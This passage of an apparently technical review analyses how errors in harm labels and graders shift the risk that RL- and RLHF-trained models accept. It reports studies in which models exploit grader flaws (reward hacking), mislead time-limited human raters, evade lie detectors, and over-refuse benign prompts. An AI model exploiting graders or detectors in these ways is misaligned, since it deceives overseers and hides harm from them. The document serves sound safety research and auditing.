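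Statistical guarantees don't remove the shift. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a guarantee to Safe RLHF's limit on the average score from a cost model. Their method trains a candidate under a pessimistic version of the limit, then tests it on prompts held back from training. It returns the candidate only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. They prove that the chance of returning a model over the limit is at most a level the user picks. With that level at 10%, they saw no failures in 30 trials. However, the proof and the trials both measure harm with the learned cost model. The guarantee covers the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of prompts, so it would still hold if the cost model's labels missed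 40% of harm.

This method also leaves the meaning of the limit unclear. Chittepu and colleagues dropped the part of Safe RLHF's training that puts harmful answers on one side of zero and harmless answers on the other, and trained the cost model only on which of two answers was more harmful. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these comparisons unchanged, so the labels don't determine which answers score zero, and a limit of zero doesn't correspond to any particular level of harm.

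A system can also exceed its budget because it underestimates future costs, even when every label is right. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies this underestimation as a key cause of violations during training. It proposes storing unsafe situations in a memory and adding an extra cost when the system returns to similar ones. If the labels missed some harm, the estimated costs would be even lower, and the memory would presumably omit the situations where that harm occurred.

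The budget formula fails if a method rounds its labels before adding them up. Chirra and colleagues do this by treating an action as unsafe only if it appears mostly in segments labeled unsafe. Suppose a certain move always causes harm and nothing else in its segments does. If the evaluator catches 60% of these harms, the move still counts as a violation every time, so rounding removes the error. If the evaluator catches only 40%, the move never counts, so rounding hides all of the harm.

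### Fixed penalties

When training subtracts λ for each recorded harm, the expected penalty at a labelled step is λ times the reported risk, which has two parts:

**expected penalty = λ(s − f) × true risk + λf.**

The first part is the penalty on true harm, which falls from λ to λ(s − f). In the earlier example, where finishing a task earned 1 and λ was 50, labels with s = 0.6 and f = 0.01 lower the penalty to 29.5. The system will then accept an added chance of harm of up to 3.4%, instead of 2%, to finish one more task.

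The second part is a penalty of 0.5 for every labelled step, whether or not the step does harm. It doesn't affect the choice between options with the same number of labelled steps, but otherwise it favours those with fewer. A harmless task with a reward of 1 and three labelled steps incurs 1.5 in false-alarm penalties, so the system does better by never starting it.

A chatbot can avoid the charge by refusing. If refusals never set off a false alarm but 1% of harmless answers do, each answer costs 0.5 before any real harm enters the calculation. The model then gains by refusing every request whose answer would earn less than that. (Strictly speaking, this error is differential, because answers and refusals have different false-alarm rates.)

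False alarms therefore discourage activity in general but make the system slightly less careful about how it acts, because they reduce the added penalty for true harm. An auditor who sees a system stop early or refuse often shouldn't assume that it is also cautious when it does act.

### Preferences between two answers

Preference labels have no separate s and f, but they can be the wrong way round. Suppose a random 10% of them are. If raters truly prefer the safer answer with probability P, the labels favour it with probability 0.1 + 0.8P. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds of this probability, log(P / (1 − P)), so the fitted differences change as follows:

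| True difference in score | True preference | Preference in the labels | Fitted difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 1.83 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 2.14 |

Even the worst answer wins 10% of its comparisons, so no fitted difference can exceed 2.2. Small differences shrink by about a fifth and large ones by more than half.

Random label flips leave two equally good answers with equal scores, so they don't change the point at which a rater would be indifferent between a more helpful answer and a safer one. They do change how much risk training accepts when a style of answering has uncertain results. Suppose a bland answer scores 1 below a good one and a dangerous answer scores 5 below it. A style that usually produces good answers but sometimes produces dangerous ones scores higher on average than the bland answer as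 long as fewer than 20% of its answers are dangerous. If raters compare both the bland and the dangerous answers with the good one and 10% of the labels flip, the gaps shrink to 0.78 and 2.14, and the break-even point rises to 36%.

Shrunken scores also carry less weight against other terms in training. Developers commonly penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, as Chittepu and colleagues do. If that penalty has a weight of 1 and the model starts out equally likely to give the good answer and the dangerous one, the best possible policy under correct labels gives the dangerous answer 0.7% as often as the good one. With 10% of labels flipped, it gives the dangerous answer 12% as often.

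Actual mistakes are seldom random, though. A rater who overlooks a hidden danger tends to pick the more helpful answer. Suppose raters choose the safer answer 95% of the time when they notice the danger and 30% of the time when they don't. If 60% notice, the safer answer wins 69% of comparisons, and its lead in score is 0.8, down from 2.9 when everyone notices. If fewer than 31% notice, the safer answer loses most comparisons, and training teaches the model to prefer the dangerous one.

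### Rules that must catch a fixed share of harm

A designer may require a filter to catch, say, 95% of labelled harm while blocking as few harmless cases as possible, rather than choose a particular probability threshold. Statisticians call this *Neyman–Pearson classification*, and label errors affect it quite differently.

Missing some harms at random doesn't change such a rule. The labelled harms are still a random sample of all harms, so a filter that catches 95% of them will catch about 95% of the rest too, though the designer has fewer examples to work with. False alarms make the rule too cautious, because to catch 95% of everything labelled harmful, the filter also has to catch most of them, and they look like ordinary harmless cases.

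*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which each case has a single score. Scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for harmful cases and on 2 for harmless ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. A filter blocks every case that scores below a cut-off. With correct labels, a cut-off of 1.64 misses 5% of harmful cases and blocks 36% of harmless ones. If 15% of the cases labelled harmful are actually harmless, the cut-off that misses 5% of *labelled* harm rises to 2.52. This higher cut-off misses only 0.6% of truly harmful cases but blocks 70% of harmless ones.

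The problem is worse when harm is rarer, because false alarms then make up more of the harm reports. In the running example, 45% of the reports are wrong. At that rate, with the same two bell curves, the cut-off would rise to about 3.2 and the filter would block 89% of harmless cases.

Yao and colleagues correct the cut-off by estimating how far the labels exaggerate the harm that the filter misses. Let a be the share of "harmful" labels that are right and b the share of "harmless" labels that conceal real harm. At any cut-off, the missed share measured on the labels exceeds the true missed share by

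**gap = (1 − a) / (a − b) × (share of labelled harm blocked − share of labelled harmless cases blocked).**

Every term on the right side except a and b comes directly from the faulty labels. If no harm report is wrong, a is 1 and the gap is zero, which confirms that random missed harm doesn't matter here. In the example, a is 0.85 and b is 0.15. At the cut-off of 2.52, the filter blocks 95% of labelled harm and 74.3% of labelled harmless cases, so the gap is 4.4 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 5% of labelled harm that the filter lets through gives the true figure of 0.6%.

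The algorithm divides the cases labelled harmful into three groups. It uses the first to help train the scoring model, the second to supply candidate cut-offs, and the third, with some of the cases labelled harmless, to estimate the gap. It then picks the least strict cut-off at which the missed share measured with the labels stays within the target after subtracting the gap and allowing for chance. With plenty of data, the example's cut-off returns to about 1.64. Measured with the faulty labels, the filter will then appear to miss 13.8% of harm when it really misses 5%, so anyone monitoring it with those labels might wrongly conclude that it had failed.

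The correction is safe only if the designer does not overestimate the errors. In one simulation, 5% of the labels in each group were wrong and the aim was to miss more than 10% of harm in no more than 10% of runs. With 2,000 cases in each group, Yao and colleagues obtained these results over 1,000 runs:

| Share of wrong labels the designer assumed | Runs that missed more than 10% of harm | Harmless cases blocked |
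|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0% | 26.8% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| 5% (correct) | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 7% | 46.2% | 17.4% |

Overestimating the error rates by two percentage points breaks the safety target in almost half the runs, while underestimating them by the same amount causes some unnecessary blocking. Even an unbiased estimate failed in a further simulation, presumably because such an estimate is too high about half the time. A designer who takes the rates from an audit should therefore use the end of the confidence interval that assumes fewer wrong labels.

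In *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) extend the approach to more than two classes and estimate the error rates from the faulty labels themselves. They show that this requires an extra assumption, because one can redefine the harmful class as a blend of mostly harmful and a few harmless cases, adjust the error rates to match, and fit the observed labels exactly as well. They rule out such alternatives by assuming that the logarithm of the ratio between the classes' probability densities is a linear function of chosen features. Their method also requires nondifferential error, so it can't correct for a sensor's blind spot or a grader that responds to polite wording.

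### Errors that favour one action

When error rates differ between actions, each action has its own effective limit. Suppose action A causes harm 10% of the time and 30% of that harm is labeled as harm, while action B causes harm 5% of the time and 90% of it is labeled as harm. Without false alarms, the reported risks are 3% for A and 4.5% for B, so the more dangerous action looks safer. A stated limit of 4% would permit A and forbid B, because it allows a true risk of up to 13.3% for A but only 4.4% for B.

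If there are no false alarms and A is k times as dangerous as B, this reversal happens whenever A's sensitivity is less than 1/k of B's. For example, an action twice as dangerous as another looks safer if its sensitivity is less than half the other's. False alarms can reverse a ranking more easily when harm is rare. If the true risks are 0.2% and 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on the safer action alone makes it look about three times as dangerous as the other, even if the labels catch all harm.

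Differential error doesn't always change the ranking. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking stays the same if the error rates depend only on a case's true risk, are highest for cases near 50% risk, and the missed-harm rate doesn't grow relative to the false-alarm rate as the risk rises. These conditions could describe human raters who find borderline cases the hardest. The example of A and B breaks the last condition, because the missed-harm rate rises from 10% to 70% as the risk goes from 5% to 10%. Sensors with blind spots break the first, because two equally risky actions can differ in how visible they are. Even when the ranking stays the same, the limits can still move.

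A rule meant to catch a fixed share of harm also fails when the labels miss some kinds of harm more often than others. Suppose half of all harm is blatant and the labels record 90% of it, while the other half is disguised and they record 10%. Blatant harm then makes up 90% of the labelled harm. A filter that blocks all the blatant harm and half of the disguised harm meets a 95% target on the labels, but it misses 25% of true harm instead of the intended 5%.

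### When bias runs toward "no difference"

Epidemiologists often assume that nondifferential error biases a comparison toward "no difference", as it did in the earlier example, where an action four times as dangerous as another looked only about twice as dangerous. In an AI system, this bias makes dangerous actions look more like safe ones, which gives the system too little reason to choose the safer action. The same bias may seem conservative in a medical study because it makes researchers less likely to announce an effect.

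False alarms cause most of this bias when harm is rare. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports simulations in which the estimated odds ratio is divided by the true one, so a result of 1 means no bias. When the test missed infections at the same rate in both groups and raised no false alarms, the median results were between 1.01 and 1.03. When it caught 97.5% of infections in one group and 92.5% in the other, the results included 1.09 and 0.96, depending on which group had the better detection. A false-alarm rate of only 1% gave results between 1.08 and 1.38, and the estimate was always biased toward no difference between the groups, even when the test caught more infections in one group than in the other.

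The rule holds on average under four conditions: the error rates are exactly equal for the two actions, the labels are better than chance, the label has only two values, and errors in recording harm are unrelated to errors in recording the action. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* includes the last condition when it applies the rule to patients' responses to treatment. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* describes a typical violation of that condition, in which people report both their exposure and their illness on the same questionnaire. A log that a software agent writes itself can violate it in the same way, because one omission can leave out both a risky command and the damage it did.

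According to the same article, the rule can fail with more than two categories of exposure. Suppose three actions have true risks of 1%, 2% and 10%, and a tenth of the steps logged as the second action were really the third. The second action's apparent risk rises to 2.8%, which makes the difference between the first two look larger than it is.

Approximately equal error rates don't satisfy the equality condition. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) shows that they can exaggerate a difference even when the other conditions hold. For example, if the true risks are 2% and 1% and there are no false alarms, sensitivities of 0.63 and 0.60 produce a reported ratio of 2.1 instead of 2. Few audits could rule out a gap in sensitivity that small. The paper advises against assuming exactly equal rates unless they follow logically from the situation.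 They might if a fault deletes records at random, regardless of their contents, but are unlikely to if a person or a model reads each case.

A developer usually trains on one dataset, and recording errors can bias that dataset in the opposite direction from the average. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, simulated 500 studies of 5,000 people for each of 25 combinations of error rates. The true risk ratio was 2, and the errors were in the recorded exposure, as if a log sometimes listed the wrong action. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and no false alarms, the average estimate was 1.98, slightly closer to 1, which would mean no difference in risk. Yet in 46% of the studies, the faulty records gave a *higher* ratio than the correct records would have. Most of these overestimates were small, but with a sensitivity of 0.4, one study found a ratio of 3.27 where correct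 records gave 2.52.

The direction of an effect is sometimes easier to establish than its size. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* describes a result by VanderWeele and Hernán, who showed that a positive association between two mismeasured variables implies a positive effect if the measurement errors are uncorrelated and the effect satisfies a condition called distributional monotonicity. For harm labels, a grader that is more lenient toward one of the actions violates the first condition.

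### An experiment that changed only the labels

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (October 2026), Lyu and Rahmani measured how much the source of the labels can matter. They trained Gemma-4-12B on the same 443 pairs of answers with each of two sets of preference labels. For one set, the language model Llama 3.3 70B recorded features of each prompt and answer, such as the topic and whether the answer was a refusal, and eight fixed rules turned these features into a verdict. For the other set, Llama gave the verdict directly. The two sets differed on 93 pairs, or 21%.

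The researchers trained the model five times on each set and tested it on 1,319 benign prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 655 toxic prompts.

| | Rule-based labels | Direct verdicts | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts refused | 40.5% | 45.6% | +5.1 points (4.7 to 5.5) |
| Toxic prompts refused | 85.0% | 84.8% | −0.2 points (−0.6 to 0.1) |

Changing the labels therefore produced more refusals of benign prompts and no detectable change for toxic ones. The make-up of the data probably explains this. The 443 pairs came from a set of 465, and in 373 of those 465 the rules had labelled a helpful answer as better than an unjustified refusal. Reversing such a pair teaches the model to refuse.

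Neither set of labels was ground truth, so the experiment can't show which was more accurate or provide values of s and f for the formulas above. The rule-based labels did contain some doubtful judgements. When six people checked the features of a separate sample of prompts, Llama had found a request for step-by-step instructions in 43 prompts where the raters' most common answer was that there was none, and it had never made the opposite error. Under the rules, a request for steps on a sensitive topic makes refusal the better response, so this error would push the labels toward refusal.

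The comparison is also more limited than its small intervals suggest. The intervals reflect only variation between training runs, and the researchers selected the pairs using the rule-based labels. They counted refusals by searching the start of each answer for set patterns, which doesn't reveal whether the other answers were safe or useful. Still, the result shows that two plausible ways of labelling the same answers can produce noticeably different behaviour, and that a test on toxic prompts alone would have missed the difference.

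### Direction of the shift

In this table, "higher" means that the system accepts more true harm than its designer intended.

| Error in the labels | Training route | Shift in the risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harm missed at the same rate for all actions | Probability threshold | Higher: t becomes t / s |
| | Violation budget | Higher: d becomes d / s |
| | Fixed penalty | Higher: the price of harm falls from λ to λs |
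| | Fixed share of harm caught | None |
| False alarms at the same rate for all actions | Probability threshold | Lower: blocks everything once f reaches t |
| | Violation budget | Lower: nothing left once fH reaches d |
| | Fixed penalty | Slightly higher for each step taken, but fewer steps or more refusals |
| | Fixed share of harm caught | Lower, with many more harmless cases blocked |
| Random flips | Preferences | Equal answers stay equal, but severe harm carries too little weight |
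| Harm missed more often in the more helpful answer | Preferences | Higher: the preference can reverse |
| Harm missed more often for one action | Threshold, budget or penalty | Higher for that action: the ranking can reverse |
| Harm missed more often when disguised | Fixed share of harm caught | Higher, mostly through disguised harm |

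## Predicting what reinforcement learning does with wrong harm reports

The effective limits above assume that s and f stay at the values an audit measured. Reinforcement learning can change them, because the system produces the cases that get labelled, and each round of labels affects which cases it produces next. Two graders with the same initial error rates can therefore lead to very different systems, depending largely on whether the system can learn to cause the errors.

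Most of the evidence comes from experiments that train language models to solve maths and coding problems, with an automated grader approving or rejecting each answer. Wrong answers stand in for harm, so approving a wrong answer counts as a missed harm and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm.

### Why the learning signal depends on J

The usual training method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the grader gives each a reward of 1 if it approves and 0 if it doesn't. Training then compares each answer with its group:

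advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / spread of rewards in the group,

where the spread is the standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely. If the grader approves six of eight answers, the average is 0.75 and the spread is 0.43, so each approved answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each rejected one has −1.73. If all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

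Suppose the grader's errors are random. A harmless answer earns the reward unless it sets off a false alarm, so it earns 1 − f on average. A harmful answer earns the reward only if the grader misses the harm, so it earns 1 − s. The difference is (1 − f) − (1 − s) = s − f, which is Youden's J. Subtracting the group's average from both leaves the difference unchanged, and dividing by the spread gives

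**learning signal = J / spread of rewards.**

Rad and colleagues derive this result and use it to predict the course of training. If a share p of the answers is harmful, the grader approves a share q = 1 − f − Jp, and the spread is √(q(1 − q)). In the simplest case, with one kind of harmful answer and one kind of harmless answer, p changes at a rate proportional to

−(J / spread) × p²(1 − p)².

The factors p and 1 − p make learning slow when nearly all the answers are harmful or nearly none are. The sign of J determines whether harmful answers become more or less common. If J is positive, they eventually disappear, however small J is. If J is zero, their share drifts in no consistent direction, and if J is negative, they eventually replace the harmless ones. Rad and colleagues use the phrase "rate, not fate" to mean that errors slow training without changing where it ends, which holds as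 long as J stays positive. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps with labels that have a J of 0.5 as with perfect labels.

The formula also predicts that missed harm slows training more when over 50% of answers are harmful, and that false alarms slow it more below 50%. For example, labels with s = 1 and f = 0.7 raise false alarms but miss no harm, while labels with s = 0.3 and f = 0 miss harm but raise no false alarms. Both have a J of 0.3. When 87% of the answers are harmful, the signal is 1.56 for the labels with false alarms and 0.68 for those that miss harm. When only 2% are harmful, it is 0.66 for the labels with false alarms and 3.9 for those that miss harm. Late in training, cutting the remaining harm to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps if there are any random false alarms, but only about three times as many if there are none.

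Wrong harm reports can affect where training ends up, as well as how fast it gets there, if training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then settles where the penalty balances the learning signal. When wrong reports weaken that signal, the model settles at a more harmful point, and further training doesn't remove the extra harm.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They flipped the grader's verdicts at random and averaged the results of five runs for each setting. The table describes their settings in terms of harm.

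| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | J | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow J closely. The two settings with a J of 0.3 also differ in the direction the formula predicts for a model that starts out mostly wrong. A grader only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, although Rad and colleagues suspect their software made this case worse by scoring overlong answers as failures. The noisy runs were still behind when the experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, so it can't show whether they would have caught up.

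*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* suggests that more computing power might not make up for grading errors. It trained two smaller Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems with random grading errors, and gave some runs more computing power by having the model write more answers to each prompt. Models trained with these errors still did worse than models trained with correct grading, and each increase in computing power helped less than the one before. False alarms also did more damage than missed errors, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues found. The formula would predict this if the models solved more than half of the problems for much of the training, which is plausible for easy problems.

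Small error rates can still be fairly harmless. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the larger Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems and reversed the verdicts on a whole group of answers at a time. With correct verdicts, the model's average score late in training was 0.890 out of 1. Reversing up to 20% of the groups (s = 0.8 and f = 0.2 at 20%) lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point. Reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially. However, there were only 90 test problems, and the 95% interval for the effect at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The errors also changed each time the model saw a problem, whereas a real grader tends to repeat its mistakes.

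Models differ widely in how much random error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a maths test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another study they review, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

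Some earlier reports that reinforcement learning tolerates wrong labels rested on faulty data. Several studies had found that models learn almost as well from reference answers that are all wrong as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined one of these datasets and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the program that compared answers had missed correct ones written in a different form. When Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the answers that really were wrong, it scored 9 points lower on a standard test than after training on correct ones, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

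Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes. They checked 600 database questions with human-written reference answers and corrected 62% of them. Five models were 5–12% less accurate when trained on the original answers than when trained on the corrected ones. In their maths experiments, methods designed to compensate for label errors had failed to recover the lost accuracy.

A wrong reference answer does more damage than a random flip because it is wrong in the same way every time. The grader rejects every right answer to that question and approves one particular wrong answer. If the model sometimes gives that wrong answer, J is negative for that question, even if J is well above zero across the whole dataset. The wrong reference answers in the maths experiment came from the model's own mistakes, so the model gave them often.

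A score can also rise when the labels carry no information. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the model had seen the test before. When given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could complete the rest for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for a Llama model. A developer could detect this problem by doing a comparison run with random labels.

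### Errors shared by a whole group

Comparing an answer with seven others averages out the grader's mistakes only if those mistakes are independent. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B write eight answers to each of about 25,000 maths problems, and found a correlation of 0.53 between grading errors on answers to the same problem. By the formula used earlier for panels of graders, eight answers provide only 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent checks. The errors clustered strongly when the answer was a fraction or a symbolic expression, and hardly at all when it included a unit. Part of the correlation may arise because the grader errs more often on every answer to a hard problem.

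Errors shared by a whole group of answers may do less damage than scattered ones. When Plesner and colleagues reversed every verdict in 10% of groups, the final score was 0.883, almost the same as with correct verdicts (0.884). When they reversed 10% of answers individually, the score was 0.863, though that figure comes from only two runs. Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so 90% of groups push the model in the right direction and 10% push it equally hard in the wrong one. Reversing single answers distorts the comparisons within many more groups.

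The effect of a grader's blind spot depends on whether it covers all the answers to a prompt or only some of them. If the grader overlooks the harm in every answer about a certain topic, it approves all eight answers and the model learns nothing from the group. Training doesn't correct the harm on that topic, but it doesn't directly encourage it either. If the grader overlooks harm only in answers worded a certain way, those answers score higher than the other harmful answers in the group, and training makes the wording more common. An auditor can look for this second kind of blind spot by relabelling several answers to the same prompt and checking whether the grader's errors correlate with some feature of the answer.

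### Patterned errors: delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can learn to trigger or avoid a grader's errors. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that a program can grade perfectly. They planted errors in the grader and tracked both the reward and the true score for 500 steps. Before training, the models got 21% and 16% of answers right. The table shows the share of right answers on new problems after training.

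| Error planted in the grader | In harm terms | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | Random false alarms | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Approves a random half of wrong answers | Random missed harm | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Patterned false alarms | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack the mark | Patterned false alarms | 85.1% | 84.6% |
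| Approves wrong answers within 10% of the truth | Patterned missed harm | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | Patterned missed harm | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything containing "python" | Patterned missed harm | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Patterned false alarms mostly delayed learning, because the models could avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every right answer written in English, so its false-alarm rate began close to 1. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, while OLMo found a way to confuse the program that identified the language. This recovery has limits, because a model gets no useful signal in an area of work where the grader rejects everything. "Delay" also understates some of the results in the table, since OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after training with random false alarms.

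Missed errors that followed a pattern did far more damage. A grader that approved nearly right answers was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers then earned the reward, so their advantages shrank toward zero and the true score stopped improving. A developer who watched only the reward, which looked excellent, would have thought that training had succeeded.

The two planted words had such different effects because they came with different habits. A model that opened with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, so rewarding the word didn't harm its arithmetic but removed most of the incentive to improve. A model that used "python" wrote something resembling a program and then made up its output, so rewarding that word taught the model to stop calculating.

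Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a pattern's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that answers containing the pattern would have had under a perfect grader. A positive value means the pattern tends to accompany right answers. They planted about 60 three-word phrases in the grader, one per training run. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a positive value could also spread and cause a plateau, because the model picked them up as it learned to answer correctly. Rare phrases with a negative value mostly died out and did no damage.

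The grader's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. One test halved the range of wrong answers that the grader approved, so that it accepted only those above the correct answer or only those below it. The grader made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the errors consistently pushed the model in one direction. The outcome also depended on how reliably the grader rewarded the flaw. When it approved only 80% of wrong answers containing "python", training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting the flaw. A model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the flaw had no effect on it.

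Occasional correct grading had a limited benefit. With a perfect grader on one step in ten, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a perfect grader on every second step, and even then, in most cases, the models kept producing the pattern and learned to combine it with correct work.

These results suggest that a system will learn to avoid false alarms that follow a pattern and to exploit missed harm that follows a pattern. But the tasks were arithmetic, not harm avoidance. A system can easily avoid false alarms about harm by refusing to answer, whereas refusing doesn't solve a sum. How much a system gains from exploiting missed harm also depends on how often it would otherwise lose the reward. At the start of the arithmetic experiments, roughly 80% of answers were wrong, so the model had a great deal to gain from a word that guaranteed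 approval. A system that already behaves harmlessly 98% of the time would gain much less, unless the harmful behaviour brings some other reward.

Graders with natural flaws have produced similar results. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with a language-model grader that tended to approve certain stock openings. Eventually 94% of the model's outputs consisted of one such opening. With another grader, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Not every flaw grows this way. Another model was trained on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The flaw inflated its training reward by about 8 points, but the model didn't exploit it more over 800 steps, and its score on new problems was unaffected. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the error rate matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the error. They also note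 that 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model, so the evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests.

### How a system comes to favour the harm its labels miss

Most harm labels detect some kinds of harm better than others. Suppose a system causes 100 harms in a month. Ninety are easy to see, and the labels catch 90% of them. The other ten are hard to see, and the labels catch 10% of them. Training then cuts the easy-to-see harms to 9, but the hard-to-see harms rise to 20.

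| | Harms before | Labelled before | Harms after | Labelled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see (s = 0.9) | 90 | 81 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Hard to see (s = 0.1) | 10 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 29 | 10.1 |

Reported harm falls by 88%, but true harm falls by only 71%. Overall sensitivity drops from 0.82 to 0.35, even though the labels are as good at detecting each kind of harm as before. A developer who corrected the new figure with the old sensitivity would estimate about 12 harms (10.1 / 0.82) when there were 29. Sensitivity would have fallen to 0.48 even if the hidden harms had stayed at ten, because training removes the harms that are easiest to detect.

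Hidden harm rises because training makes answers more common when their reward is above average. Suppose half of a model's answers are harmless, 45% do visible harm and 5% do hidden harm. Without false alarms, their average rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the overall average is 0.59. Answers with hidden harm are above that average, so they become more common. Once visible harm has nearly disappeared, answers with hidden harm are compared mainly with harmless ones and should decline, but slowly, because their average reward is only 0.1 lower.

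Hidden harm won't decline even this slowly if it helps the system finish its task and earns more than 0.1 extra reward, or if more than 10% of harmless answers set off false alarms. In either case, hidden harm earns more reward on average than the harmless answer. With f at 0.15, J is 0.67 for all the harm in the example but −0.05 for hidden harm alone. For training to succeed, J must therefore be positive for each kind of harm, since it can be positive overall even when training makes one kind more common.

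A fixed penalty has the same weakness. The earlier penalty of 50 per recorded harm averages 45 per visible harm but only 5 per hidden harm.

Everitt and colleagues described this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), before language models made it common. An agent whose sensors sometimes report too high a reward may come to prefer the situations where this happens. Gupta and Joshi cite this theory for the result that a few corrupted situations can lead to nearly the worst possible outcome. Averaging more data doesn't help if the sensor is always wrong in the same situations.

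*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found the same effect with human raters. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were no better at answering reading questions or writing programs, but people with limited time to check approved more of their wrong answers. The share of wrong answers approved rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Training the models therefore lowered the raters' sensitivity without changing the raters themselves.

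Automated graders can lose sensitivity in the same way. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a grader working without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. That study didn't involve training, but another used a weak language model to grade medical answers against a list of criteria during training. Among the criteria that the grader newly judged the answers to meet, the share it judged wrongly rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. A stronger grader showed no such trend, which suggests that the shift isn't inevitable.

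### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured how this shift depends on a detector's sensitivity. They built a set of about 65,000 questions to an AI assistant, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts the information the assistant was given. They trained a lie detector on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, using correct labels for 5% of the examples. Simulated raters then used the detector to label the rest. These raters valued a truthful answer at 1, a detected lie at −1 and an undetected lie at 2. The last value represents raters who find an unnoticed lie more pleasing than the truth.

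If the detector missed lies at random, a lie would be worth 2 − 3s on average. Lying would then be worthwhile only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. But in the experiment, models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of answers whenever sensitivity was below roughly 75%. With a sensitivity of 57%, one model lied 93% of the time, even though the detector raised so few false alarms that J was also about 0.57. With a sensitivity of 95%, another model lied only 8% of the time.

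The gap between one third and three quarters probably arises because the model tried many answers during training and learned which kinds earned a high reward, and those were mostly lies that the detector missed. The detector's sensitivity to the original examples therefore no longer matched its sensitivity to the model's own answers. The detector still rated many of the new lies as more suspicious than truthful answers, so a stricter threshold could have caught them, but it would also have flagged more truthful answers.

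The training method also made a large difference. Cundy and Gleave compared GRPO with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and never has the model try out its own answers. DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic sensitivities, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. A DPO model can learn that raters often prefer lies, but it has little chance to discover which lies the detector misses.

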